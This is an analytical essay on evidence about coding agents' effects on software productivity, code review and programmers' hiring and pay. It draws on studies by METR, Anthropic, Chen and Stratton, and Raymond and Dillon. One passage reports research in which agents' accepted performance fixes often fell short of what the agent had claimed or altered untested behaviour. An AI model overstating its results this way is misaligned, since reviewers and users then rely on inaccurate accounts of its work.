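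METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). The pilot randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. That speedup is relative to the older model, not to working without AI. The script's speed is also easy to measure, so the result may not carry over to a task such as finding out what a dental clinic wants from its software.

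### What employees say about their own speed

Employees of AI companies report far larger gains than the experiments found. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in late 2025, and they reported a 50 per cent rise in productivity, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. By April 2026, the company's staff estimated their speedup at about four times.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the April figure is very unlikely to hold for the whole job. AI would have to be as valuable as letting every technical employee work four hours in each hour, including time spent in meetings, thinking and writing. A fourfold speedup of the whole job would save three-quarters of all working time, but most software engineers spend a fifth of their week or less coding. Some employees may have been thinking only of the tasks they give to AI.

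Estimates of how much AI helps depend on whether people are asked about speed or value. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI made them a median of three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as making a chart nobody had asked for. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

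Records of AI use have a similar problem, since they cover only the tasks that people chose to give to the AI. METR (2026) took 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its staff and used a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The implied speedups ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. METR's researcher therefore treats these as a soft upper limit on the true uplift.

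In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers also each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if the new code is as good as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents more than double a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree, and the quality of the new code is the hardest part of his calculation to check.

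### How much faster Anthropic improves its models

METR's autumn study, which found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, avoids some of these problems because it measured the models themselves. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the central measurement, an index of many benchmarks plotted against the date when each model became available to most employees. Since October 2025, scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

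The team would not have been surprised if the overall pace had really increased by a factor of 1.3 or 3 rather than 2. A slow period before October 2025 may have made the increase look larger than it was.

A doubling is much less than the twelvefold speedup that staff reported in October's informal polls. The polls were emoji votes on the company's chat system, and METR treats the results as very loose evidence. One reason for the gap is that researchers need computing power as well as labour. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait a week for the result.

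Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the two numbers are consistent. Models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and experimental computing power. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that computing power follows its earlier trend, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Labour must therefore become four to nine times as productive. She raises this to about ten because the easier ideas run out sooner when research speeds up.

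The answer depends heavily on how much labour contributes to discovery. If the rate of discovery grew with labour to the power 0.7 instead of 0.5, the same two-to-threefold acceleration would need labour to be only 2.7 to 4.8 times as productive. Cotra says her estimate is very uncertain. The calculation doesn't independently test the polls, so its agreement with them could be a coincidence.

Anthropic is still the clearest case of a company where a large gain in coding has partly reached the finished product. METR saw nothing that would obviously stop the pace from rising further, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Anthropic is also unusual because its product is a model whose quality its staff can score within hours, while most employers sell software that customers have to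 find useful.

### What happened at 718 companies

The most informative study of ordinary employers is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). It uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software that tracks engineering teams. The August version covers about 300 million events, including code changes, meetings and progress on assigned work, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

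Chen and Stratton used difference-in-differences. Suppose the dental booking company adopts coding agents in March, and its engineers go from submitting 100 code changes a month to 130. Over the same months, a similar company without agents goes from 100 to 107. The first company would probably have gained about 7 without agents too, so the estimated effect of the agents is the remaining 23. Chen and Stratton made this comparison across hundreds of firms that adopted at different times, comparing early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all.

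The method works only if the two groups would have followed similar paths without the agents. If companies tended to buy agents just as they launched an ambitious new product, the estimated effect of the agents would include work that the product had caused. Chen and Stratton argue that the date of adoption depends largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take, which has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. That is plausible but not certain, since a firm in a hurry can speed up these steps.

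Coding assistants had small effects, and only one, a 9 per cent rise in saved code changes, was statistically significant. Agents had larger effects, raising lines of code by 30 per cent and pull requests (bundles of changes that engineers submit for colleagues to review) by 23 per cent.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work with Jira, a program that companies use to track tasks. They counted resolved issues, which are tasks whose code has gone into use, and resolved "epics", which are whole features or projects that teams have finished. Neither count rose significantly after firms adopted agents, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12 per cent, which is about half of the gain in pull requests. Teams might have started putting more work into each issue, which would hide a real gain, so Chen and Stratton predicted how long an engineer would need for each one. The average predicted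 time did not change.

Employment did not change detectably either. Chen and Stratton counted all of a firm's workers through LinkedIn profiles and its engineers through activity in Jellyfish. The estimates for agents rule out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent in total employment and more than 13.8 per cent in engineering employment, so a typical firm could have cut one engineer in eight without the study detecting it. Agents had also been widely available for only about a year when the data ended, which is little time for a company to change its staffing.

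A second large study found a similar pattern among individuals. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, according to Hyrax's *Code Writes Itself. Review Doesn't. The MIT/Wharton Numbers* (2026). The Chinese news site Huxiu's *MIT与沃顿研究：AI编码智能体显著提升代码量但发布版本仅增20%* (2026) gives the figures for each stage of the work. The GitHub column below covers developers who used agents that work alongside them, and includes the effect of any autocomplete they already had.

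| Rise after adopting agents | 718 firms | GitHub developers |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 30% | 741% |
| Pull requests | 23% | 65% |
| Finished work | Not significant, at most 12% (Jira issues) | 20% (releases) |

The two studies differ hugely on lines of code but agree much better about finished work. The gap in lines of code arises because Chen and Stratton count a firm as an adopter even if many of its engineers hardly use the agent, while the GitHub study follows people who use one. Enthusiasts also tend to start new projects, where an agent can produce thousands of lines in an hour.

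Demirer and his colleagues summarise the loss with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This measures how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of another, and at zero the two combine in fixed proportions, like engines and car bodies. If *C* is the code that reaches review, *H* is the human work that follows, and the two count equally, finished output is

(½ *C*⁻³ + ½ *H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

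With *H* unchanged and 65 per cent more pull requests, output rises by 18 per cent, close to the measured 20 per cent. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26 per cent. The equal weights are an illustrative assumption, but output would have a ceiling whatever the weights, as long as people do the later work at the old speed.

### Why review absorbs the gain

Chen and Stratton trace the loss to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers commented more and sent back a larger share of changes. In their model, AI affects both how much code engineers write and how good it is. Extra code lengthens the review queue, and worse code lengthens it further because faulty changes must be reviewed again.

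An example with invented numbers shows how quickly review work can grow. A team submits 100 changes a week, each review takes an hour, and reviewers send back a fifth of the changes they review. Each change then needs 1.25 reviews on average, so review takes 125 hours a week. With agents, the team submits 123 changes and reviewers send back two-fifths. Each change now needs 1.67 reviews, and the total rises to 205 hours. If reviewers still have only 125 hours, they approve 75 changes, down from 100 before the team used agents. To approve all 123, the engineers have to use the time they saved on coding for review.

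Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the study, notes that requests for changes per pull request nearly doubled while the size of pull requests stayed the same. This suggests that poor first drafts slow review more than the volume of code does. If so, adding reviewers would not fix the underlying problem, but an agent that wrote better code could shorten the queue. The article also mentions that some firms tightened their approval rules after outages, which would lengthen reviews regardless of code quality.

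Some delays have nothing to do with AI. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that only one senior colleague could approve changes on a project, and that this colleague looked at them about once a week.

The number of resolved Jira issues may also have stayed flat because companies had no more work to give. A team that completes what its product managers have planned for the quarter will resolve about the same number of issues however fast it codes. The longer reviews are evidence for a review bottleneck, but they don't rule out this explanation, and each could be true at different firms.

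### Whether AI can review the code too

AI could take over review as it took over coding. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the researchers who ran the GitHub study expect better AI to ease the human bottlenecks. Many teams already use AI for review. According to GitHub figures cited in Osmani's *Agentic Code Review*, Copilot has carried out more than 60 million reviews, a tenfold increase in under a year, and more than one in five reviews on GitHub involves an agent.

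Companies that have tried AI review report faster delivery. Wang (2026) says in *Code review bottlenecks* that the median wait for a first review at his company, Assembled, rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16 after it adopted coding agents, while engineers completed only slightly more changes. Assembled then built an automated reviewer that approves low-risk changes, and Wang calls the early results very promising. Jellyfish found that its own engineers who used Bugbot, an AI reviewer, shipped about twice as many pull requests as before and received 39 per cent fewer requests for changes. But their typical pull request took 17.8 hours to complete, compared with 5.5 for other engineers. Jellyfish attributes this to more changes competing for the same human reviewers, which means human review was still the bottleneck.

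Both companies describe their own engineers, and keen developers tend to adopt new tools first. The larger studies are less encouraging. In one analysis of 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects, summarised in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), AI agents were associated with faster decisions in some projects but not with better reviews. Another, of 3,109 pull requests, found a lot of noise in the agents' comments. An AI reviewer that raises ten trivial points about the dental reminders and misses the time-zone fault takes up an engineer's time without making the code safer.

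Faster approval also does harm if faulty code gets through. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li et al., 2026) examined changes that agents had submitted to make software run faster. The researchers reran 30 that maintainers had accepted. Eighteen met the researchers' requirements, three fell short of what the agent had claimed, and nine produced no significant improvement or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that no test covered. Only 11 per cent of all the agents' performance fixes came with a speed test, so reviewers often had only the agent's description to rely on.

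*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed the code of five agents after projects had accepted it and did not find the build-up of maintenance problems that many engineers had feared, at least over the period it covered. This may be because the agents write cautious, conventional code, or because people give them only small, well-defined tasks. The agents differed widely. The odds that a project would later undo a change were half those of the comparison group for the best agent and 1.31 times as high for the worst, so a company can cut its review work considerably by choosing a better agent. The study still concludes that review capacity is becoming the bottleneck, since every pull request from Copilot's agent already takes several human reviews.

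Others expect the gain to arrive once companies have reorganised, as factories did after electrification. How a project organises its work matters a lot. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) compared pull requests by agents and people in the same GitHub projects. About two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests took came from differences between projects that the type of change, the agent and the project's visible features could not explain. Being in a slow project multiplied the typical wait by about 2.8 for agents' changes and 2.2 for people's. Slow organisations therefore lose more when they adopt agents, and have more to gain by changing how they approve work.

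There is little sign yet that firms have made this change. Chen and Stratton's revision of 14 November adds five months of data, extending to August 2026, and covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff (2026) had already argued that developers now produce code faster than they can read it, and *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* takes the new version as support. Five months is a short time for a reorganisation, and many firms in the sample adopted agents only recently. Firms that adopted early should show the improvement first, so comparing them with later adopters would be a better test than the average.

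### Results that would show the bottleneck has gone

The clearest sign that faster coding produces more finished software would be completed work rising in step with code. If agents raise pull requests by 23 per cent, a study like Chen and Stratton's should find that firms complete about 20 per cent more issues and epics, of the same average size. That would be well above the August estimates, which rule out any increase over 12 per cent.

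Shorter review queues alone would not be enough, because a company can empty its queue in a day by approving everything. The rates of reverted changes, outages and repairs to recent features would also have to stay level for at least a year, because some faults take that long to appear.

A large company could settle the question by randomly sending half of its low-risk changes to an AI reviewer alone and the other half to people, then comparing delivery speed and the faults found over the next twelve months. If the two halves had similar fault rates, it could extend the experiment to riskier changes such as payments. Random assignment would remove the main weakness in the reports from Assembled and Jellyfish, where the company or its engineers chose which changes the AI would review.

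Even if review sped up safely, completed work might not rise. The limit would then be deciding what to build, or a lack of customer requests. Engineers would have spare time, and the company could maintain its output with fewer of them. A review bottleneck slows the gains from AI, but it also gives engineers work to do.

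## What has happened to programmers' jobs, hiring and pay so far

Reviewing code has taken up much of the time that coding agents save, so most employers have had little reason to cut engineers. This fits official figures, in which the number of US software developers has kept growing slowly. But US companies now hire fewer than half as many software engineers a year as at the 2022 peak, and the fall has hurt people looking for a first job the most. Higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom explain a large part of the drop in hiring. Economists disagree about how much of the rest is due to AI.

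### Jobs, pay and unemployment

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,905,400 jobs for developers, testers and quality assurance analysts in 2025, with median pay of $134,040. The Bureau's expectations for developers alone changed between its last two ten-year projections. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* gives the older one, and WageDex reprints the newer one, from August 2026.

| Software developers | 2024–34 projection | 2025–35 projection |
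|---|---|---|
| Jobs in the first year | 1,693,800 | 1,717,800 |
| Jobs in the last year | 1,961,400 | 1,892,600 |
| Growth | 16% | 10% |
| Openings a year | 115,200 | 95,300 |

The number of developers rose by 24,000, or 1.4 per cent, between 2024 and 2025. The Bureau still cut its forecast for the final year by about 69,000 jobs, even though the new forecast ends a year later. A cut of that size is notable because the Bureau is cautious about new technology, but slower expected growth in the industries that employ developers could also explain it.

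Median pay for developers was $135,980 in 2025, about 2 per cent above the Bureau's figure of $133,080 for 2024. Prices rose slightly more than that, so real pay was roughly flat. The median can also change when nobody's pay does. If five engineers earn $90,000, $110,000, $130,000, $150,000 and $170,000, the median is $130,000. If the most junior one leaves and isn't replaced, the median rises to $140,000. Because employers are hiring fewer beginners, pay for a given level of experience might have fallen even though median real pay was flat.

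These totals describe 2025, when few companies had used coding agents for more than a few months. Monthly figures are more recent but cover a much wider group of workers. Unemployment in technology occupations was 2.8 per cent in July, compared with 4.3 per cent nationally, according to figures from the US trade association CompTIA reported in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS's *美国就业市场整体下滑，但科技行业逆势增岗，软件开发岗最多* (2026). Employers posted 46,082 adverts for software developers that month, more than for any other technology job. Early this month, CompTIA's *Technology workforce grows outside the tech sector* (2026) said technology employment was on solid footing and hiring was well ahead of last year. AP's *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that the wider economy was weaker, though national unemployment fell to 4 per cent.

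Low unemployment is weak evidence that technology workers who lose their jobs find new ones in the field. In July, the number of people working in technology occupations fell by about 26,000, and their unemployment rate also fell. CBINEWS takes this to mean that displaced workers were quickly finding new jobs, but employment in technology occupations would not have dropped if those jobs had been in technology. More likely, the workers took other work or stopped looking, unless the changes are just noise in the monthly data.

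The official unemployment rate for programmers leaves out the people AI is most likely to affect. Unemployment statistics count only people who are actively looking for work, as TechInformed points out. They also assign each unemployed person to the occupation of their last job, so a computer science graduate who has spent a year applying for programming jobs and has never held one does not raise the rate for programmers.

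### A hiring slump that began before the AI tools

US adverts for software developers on the job site Indeed peaked in early 2022 at more than twice their pre-pandemic level. By early 2025 they had fallen to about two-thirds of the pre-pandemic level. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) uses two other data sets. The first covers more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide, where engineering openings grew by 29 per cent in 2024, 15 per cent in 2025 and 2.5 per cent over the past year, though there are fewer now than in March. In the second, which tracks people who change jobs, US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, compared with 239,000 at the 2022 peak.

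Since January 2024, openings in these data have risen by 44 per cent and hires have fallen by 17 per cent. Rachitsky concludes that good engineers are getting harder to hire. But the openings are worldwide and the hires are American, so companies may instead be filling the new jobs abroad. Raymond and Dillon's study of GitHub Copilot offers some evidence against a shortage of candidates. Firms in the study that faced a decision on Copilot advertised fewer technical jobs but did not take longer to fill them.

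The timing of the slump makes AI unlikely to be its main cause. At the 5,414 large firms that Raymond and Dillon studied, monthly technical hiring rose from 2.5 to 3.0 per cent of technical staff during 2021. It started falling in March 2022, when the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates and ten months before companies could buy Copilot. Higher rates matter to software companies because many spend borrowed or investors' money on engineers years before a product earns anything. From 2022, US tax law also made companies deduct software development costs over several years instead of all at once, until Congress reversed the rule for domestic work in 2025.

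Firms that never bought Copilot went through the same hiring slump. Their overall monthly hiring rate fell by a third between January 2022 and December 2024, from 2.7 to 1.8 per cent. Some of their engineers may have used other AI tools, but that drop is far larger than informal chatbot use in 2023 could plausibly explain.

### What Copilot did to hiring

Comparing firms that bought Copilot with firms that didn't is not enough to isolate AI's effect on jobs, because the buyers had hired unusually fast in the 2021 boom and their hiring had further to fall. When Raymond and Dillon made this simple comparison around the release of ChatGPT, buyers' technical hiring had fallen by 10.1 per cent relative to other firms, yet their technical headcount was 6.7 per cent higher. The first result could be taken as evidence that AI destroys jobs and the second that it creates them, but both mostly reflect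 the earlier boom.

Raymond and Dillon avoided this problem by using the timing of large companies' regular GitHub contract reviews. All the firms already paid GitHub to store their code, and adding Copilot took much less effort during a review, when their lawyers, security staff and buyers were already involved. GitHub had set the review dates before Copilot went on sale in January 2023, so whether a firm got an easy chance to buy it in February or November of that year was mostly a matter of chance.

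A year after its review, a firm was 19.3 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than a firm still waiting for one. Its monthly technical hiring was 7.6 per cent lower. The review can't have affected hiring at firms whose decision about Copilot it didn't change, so the firms it did change must account for the whole difference. In logarithms, which economists use so that percentage changes add up, the calculation is

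−0.079 / 0.193 ≈ −0.41,

which means 34 per cent fewer hires a month at those firms. The same calculation with quarterly data gives 29 per cent, the figure that Raymond and Dillon emphasise. An average firm that would have hired 55 technical workers in a quarter hired 39.

The 29 per cent estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 61 per cent to a rise of 9 per cent. The 7.6 per cent estimate is statistically significant and holds up under several checks. Reviews before Copilot existed had no effect on technical hiring, so the fall was not simply due to firms resetting their budgets at review time. Hiring of accountants did not change after a review, so the firms had not frozen all office recruitment. The fall also built up slowly and was clearest in the third and fourth quarters, as one would expect if engineers first had to receive the tool and get used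 to it.

Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 per cent, which accounted for most of the cut. Raymond and Dillon used a language model to estimate from old job descriptions how much of each role consisted of coding, which ranged from 47 per cent for software engineers to 5 per cent for design engineers. Hiring fell in junior jobs that consisted largely of coding, but neither seniority nor coding share predicted the fall by itself. Before Copilot, 72 per cent of junior technical recruits went into code-heavy roles, and the estimates imply that adoption cut this to 52 per cent. Hiring of experienced software engineers did not detectably fall, although new recruits had on average 1.3 more years since their degree.

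Departures of existing workers rose by a statistically insignificant 2.9 per cent, and the data rule out a rise of more than about 12 per cent. Total technical headcount also barely changed. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month, so cutting hiring by 7.6 per cent means 16 fewer recruits in a year, or 2 per cent of the technical staff. A change that small was well below what Chen and Stratton's study could detect, which helps explain why they found no effect on employment.

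One author works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and has a commercial interest in showing that its tools save on salaries. But the study's design would be difficult to manipulate to get a chosen result, and few companies would want to promote a product by linking it to a 40 per cent fall in junior recruitment.

The average firm in the study is 47 years old and employs more than 8,000 people, so the results provide little evidence about start-ups. The data end in June 2025, so the estimates don't measure the effect of agents. The data can't show what happened to the people these firms turned away, who may have found work at smaller companies or in other technical jobs. They also can't distinguish firms that needed fewer juniors from firms whose managers only expected to need fewer.

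Raymond and Dillon use their results to estimate how much of the wider slump in technical hiring Copilot caused. Quarterly technical hiring at the average firm fell by 16.1 people between 2022 and 2024.

| Assumption about who the estimate applies to | Hires lost to Copilot, per firm per quarter | Share of the slump |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm, at the average effect of a review | 1.7 | 10% |
| Only buyers that the review prompted | 3.0 | 19% |
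| All buyers, at the full 29 per cent | 8.1 | 51% |

The bottom row relies on the untested assumption that enthusiasts who bought Copilot early cut hiring as much as firms that needed encouragement to buy it, so I would put more weight on the first two rows. Even if the bottom row is right, half of the slump is due to interest rates, over-hiring, tax or something else.

### Adverts after agents arrived

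Coding agents spread after Raymond and Dillon's data end. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) tracks how fast, using data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. The data cover about 2 per cent of the tokens (chunks of text somewhat shorter than a word) that AI models process worldwide. The paper counts a response as agentic if it ends with the model calling another program, for example to run a test or edit a file.

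| Month | Tokens processed (trillions) | Agentic share |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2.2 | 0.3% |
| September 2025 | 21.4 | 8.5% |
| December 2025 | 26.0 | 21.5% |
| April 2026 | 91.2 | 53.9% |
| September 2026 (27 days) | 483.3 | 76.8% |

Agentic token use on OpenRouter grew about 200-fold in the year to September 2026. This overstates the growth in useful work, because agents process far more text per request than chatbots. Coding requests averaged 61,007 tokens, against 9,477 for requests that involved neither coding nor agents. OpenRouter's growth also inflates the totals. But its users pay for what they use, so the rise reflects real spending and not just curiosity.

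Borri and colleagues tested whether firms more exposed to agents advertised fewer jobs. They used 26 weeks of share prices to estimate each listed US company's exposure, measuring how closely its returns, after adjusting for the overall market, moved with weekly growth in agentic tokens. A company has a high exposure score if its adjusted returns tend to be higher in weeks when agent use jumps. The researchers matched these scores to 34.8 million job adverts from 1,784 companies.

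Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025, and the agentic share of tokens, which had been flat for four months, began to climb. Before that date, job adverts grew at similar rates at high-exposure and low-exposure firms. In the six months afterwards, growth was 4.73 per cent lower for each standard deviation of exposure. A firm that investors considered clearly more exposed than average placed roughly 95 adverts for every 100 placed by an otherwise similar firm with average exposure.

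As in the Copilot study, the effect fell on beginners. Adverts for non-senior jobs grew 4.54 per cent more slowly per standard deviation, while the effect on senior jobs was statistically insignificant. The effect was largest for adverts that didn't ask for skill with AI tools. Advertised pay did not fall.

Share prices measure exposure only indirectly. Each score rests on only 26 weekly observations, so some companies will look exposed by chance, which would make the true effect larger than the estimate. A more serious worry is that investors may bid up a company's shares for reasons that also affect its hiring, such as a cost-cutting plan. Borri and colleagues checked the scores against companies' later regulatory filings and found that more exposed companies were more likely to mention AI agents, but only by about 1.4 percentage points per standard deviation of exposure.

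The study covers every occupation, and in its longer-run comparison the effect was largest in health companies, which employ few programmers. It is therefore better evidence that agents are slowing junior recruitment in general than that they are affecting software engineers. Because it compares firms with each other, it would have found no effect if agents had cut adverts by the same proportion everywhere. And it would have found an effect if adverts had only moved from exposed firms to their competitors, leaving the total unchanged.

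### The dispute about young workers

The best-known evidence on beginners is a Stanford study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, first released in August 2025. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of US workers. The first version found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers, and a revision that November raised the figure to 16 per cent. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. According to Borri and colleagues' summary of the 2026 version, employment growth has been weaker for young workers in exposed jobs, mainly because of reduced hiring.

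Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, cites a Stanford study as showing that employment among young software developers had fallen nearly 20 per cent from its 2024 peak. The study did find a fall of nearly 20 per cent, but from a peak in late 2022. The date matters because a decline that started in 2022 overlaps almost exactly with the general hiring slump, while one that started in 2024 would have come after most of that slump, just as AI tools were becoming useful.

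Critics argue that the occupations most exposed to AI, with programming at the top, are also among the most sensitive to interest rates. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues reply that they compare workers within the same firm in the same month, so if higher rates force a company to cut back, that affects its exposed and unexposed staff alike and doesn't change the comparison. They also find the pattern when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

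The reply deals with shocks that hit a whole firm, but a firm that cuts back usually stops hiring beginners first. It may also stop hiring junior programmers before junior receptionists if it over-hired programmers in 2021. Raymond and Dillon raise a similar objection to all studies that rank occupations by exposure to AI. In their data, an occupation's exposure did not predict where hiring fell unless they also separated junior from senior jobs. Borri and colleagues found that the usual exposure rankings did little to predict a firm's job adverts.

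Three groups of researchers, using payroll records, software contracts and share prices, have all found that employers are hiring fewer young people where AI is most useful. The studies have different weaknesses, so a single flaw is unlikely to explain all the results. I think it is now fairly clear that AI is reducing the hiring of beginners, but not by how much.

A fourth, more cautious study, published by Anthropic in March 2026, found no systematic rise in unemployment in highly exposed occupations since late 2022. It found that young workers were about 14 per cent less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, though this result was barely statistically significant. As TechInformed notes, some of those not hired may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or gone back to college. The study also found that large language models could in theory help with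 94 per cent of tasks in computing and mathematics, but that people used Claude for far fewer. A ranking of occupations based on the theoretical figure would therefore overstate how much AI had already changed computing jobs.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

In February 2026 Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, announced that it would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000, saying AI tools had changed what it takes to run a company. Block had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019, so the cut undid much of its pandemic expansion and would have made sense even if language models did not exist. But Block's gross profit had grown about fivefold since 2019, so it would be running a far larger business with about 50% more people. AI might explain some of that, though Block was already much more productive before its engineers had AI agents.

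Snap, which makes Snapchat, cut about 1,000 jobs in April 2026 while an activist investor was pressing it to reduce costs, and its chief executive also pointed to AI. Intuit, which makes the tax program TurboTax, said it was investing in AI when it dismissed about 1,800 people in 2024, but it promised to hire about the same number. AI changed whom Intuit employed, or at least how it described the change, but not the total.

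Companies have a motive to blame AI for layoffs, since investors prefer an efficient company to one that over-hired, and Block's shares jumped after its announcement. Layoff notices in New York State provide a partial check on such claims. Since March 2025, the state has asked employers giving notice of mass layoffs to tick a box if automation contributed. After roughly a year, no employer had ticked it, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, which had both talked publicly about doing more with fewer people because of AI.

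AI may have played a part even where companies left the box empty. A company that ticks it invites press and political attention and gains nothing, so the forms probably understate AI's role as much as letters to shareholders overstate it. It is also hard to say whether AI "contributed" when a manager cuts a team partly because sales are weak and partly because the remaining engineers have AI agents.

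Many executives seem to be cutting jobs because of what they expect AI to do. Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 executives for *Harvard Business Review* in December 2025. Some 39 per cent said they had made small or moderate cuts in anticipation of AI, and 21 per cent said they had made large ones. Only 2 per cent had made large cuts because of AI they were already using. The distinction matters for forecasting because if the AI disappoints, companies that cut early will have to rehire, and their layoffs will have been poor evidence of what AI can do.

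Layoff announcements are a bad source on programmers' job losses, because few companies break their totals down by occupation. Raymond and Dillon's finding that departures did not rise is much better evidence, but it covers only up to the middle of 2025. There is no equally careful study of layoffs since agents became common.

### Inside Anthropic

If AI were about to reduce demand for engineers, the effect should appear first at the companies whose staff use it most. Anthropic is one such company, and *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) uses its internal records. Since early 2025, the junior share has fallen from 27 to 9 per cent of its technical hires and from 21 to 14 per cent of its technical staff. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the report at length, adds that adverts for juniors fell especially sharply after December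 2025.

These are shares of a company that tripled in size in a year. Technical staff fell from 61 to 56 per cent of the total, so their number grew about 2.75-fold. If juniors went from 21 to 14 per cent of technical staff, their number grew about 1.8-fold. Anthropic still hires more technical people than it used to, and it probably employs more junior engineers than it did in early 2025. Headlines about a company that no longer needs juniors reflect their smaller share of the new jobs.

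AI is only one reason for the shift. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of managers who ran machine-learning teams said they were hiring less because of AI, compared with a fifth of software managers. A sought-after company like Anthropic can also pick from experienced applicants it could not have attracted two years ago. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's explanation fits the theory of bottleneck work. In an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, he said the company wanted more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Claude now runs the experiments for which an experienced researcher once needed a team.

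Programmers' work has changed more than headcount. In May 2026, agents began to run for more total hours than employees worked, and by August they ran six hours for every human hour. These figures add up the running time of sessions that employees direct, excluding waits of more than half an hour, and assume that employees work 40 hours a week. One engineer can run several agents at once, so the ratio doesn't measure how much of the work people and agents each did. Code changes per engineer were five times the rate of six months earlier, although Wilmers and colleagues warn that more code isn't necessarily better code.

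The time people have to manage agents and read their work now limits what the agents can deliver. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which relays the *Guardian*'s account of the report, employees spend about 22 per cent of their time managing agents, more than double the share a year earlier. Non-technical staff would need half their week to read everything their agents write. The median employee also spends 20 per cent more time in meetings. Hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on technical knowledge, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

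Researchers quoted in the *Guardian* questioned why Anthropic published this report shortly before an expected stock-market listing. The claim that agents outwork the staff six to one is good advertising for the agents. But the company also makes an unflattering admission, that none of its measures to protect employees helps the juniors it doesn't hire.

Anthropic is a poor model for other employers because its revenue is growing so fast. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports from Anthropic's registration filing that revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times what it had been a year earlier. At that rate of growth, a company can become several times more productive and still need more people. A company that sells booking software to dentists might get the same help from agents while its sales grow by 8 per cent,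 and it would have to find other work for its engineers.

Part of the growth at the AI companies has been in sales. Epoch AI's *Go-to-market is the top hiring category at OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that, over a year, sales and related roles rose from 17 to 31 per cent of openings at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI. Research now makes up only 12 and 7 per cent, respectively. One fast-growing group is technical people who help customers use AI. Some of them are surely engineers by training who would have been writing software five years ago, but occupational statistics won't show this move.

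### How the pattern compares with the theory

The evidence best fits the middle stage of the theory, in which agents write the code while senior engineers specify and check it. Employers have fewer openings for juniors but steady demand for experienced engineers. However, junior hiring fell earlier than the theory suggests, because Copilot reduced it while it was still an autocomplete and chat tool rather than an agent.

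The gains that theory predicts for senior engineers are harder to find. Firms that adopted Copilot hired more qualified engineers, but not more experienced ones. Advertised pay has stayed roughly flat, and official median pay has roughly kept up with prices. There are signs that demand is rising for the work around coding. In Rachitsky's data, openings for product managers, who decide what software should do, have grown by 56 per cent since the start of 2023, compared with 43 per cent for engineers. Product managers' share of hires in the main product jobs has also risen from 16 to 21 per cent since 2021.

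The lack of a boom among senior programmers may mean that demand for software is less elastic than optimists hope. It may also be too early to see a boom, because code review backlogs have kept most of the productivity gain from reaching customers and little has pushed prices down. High interest rates would also hide a modest boom. These explanations imply different outcomes over the next few years, but the data can't yet separate them.

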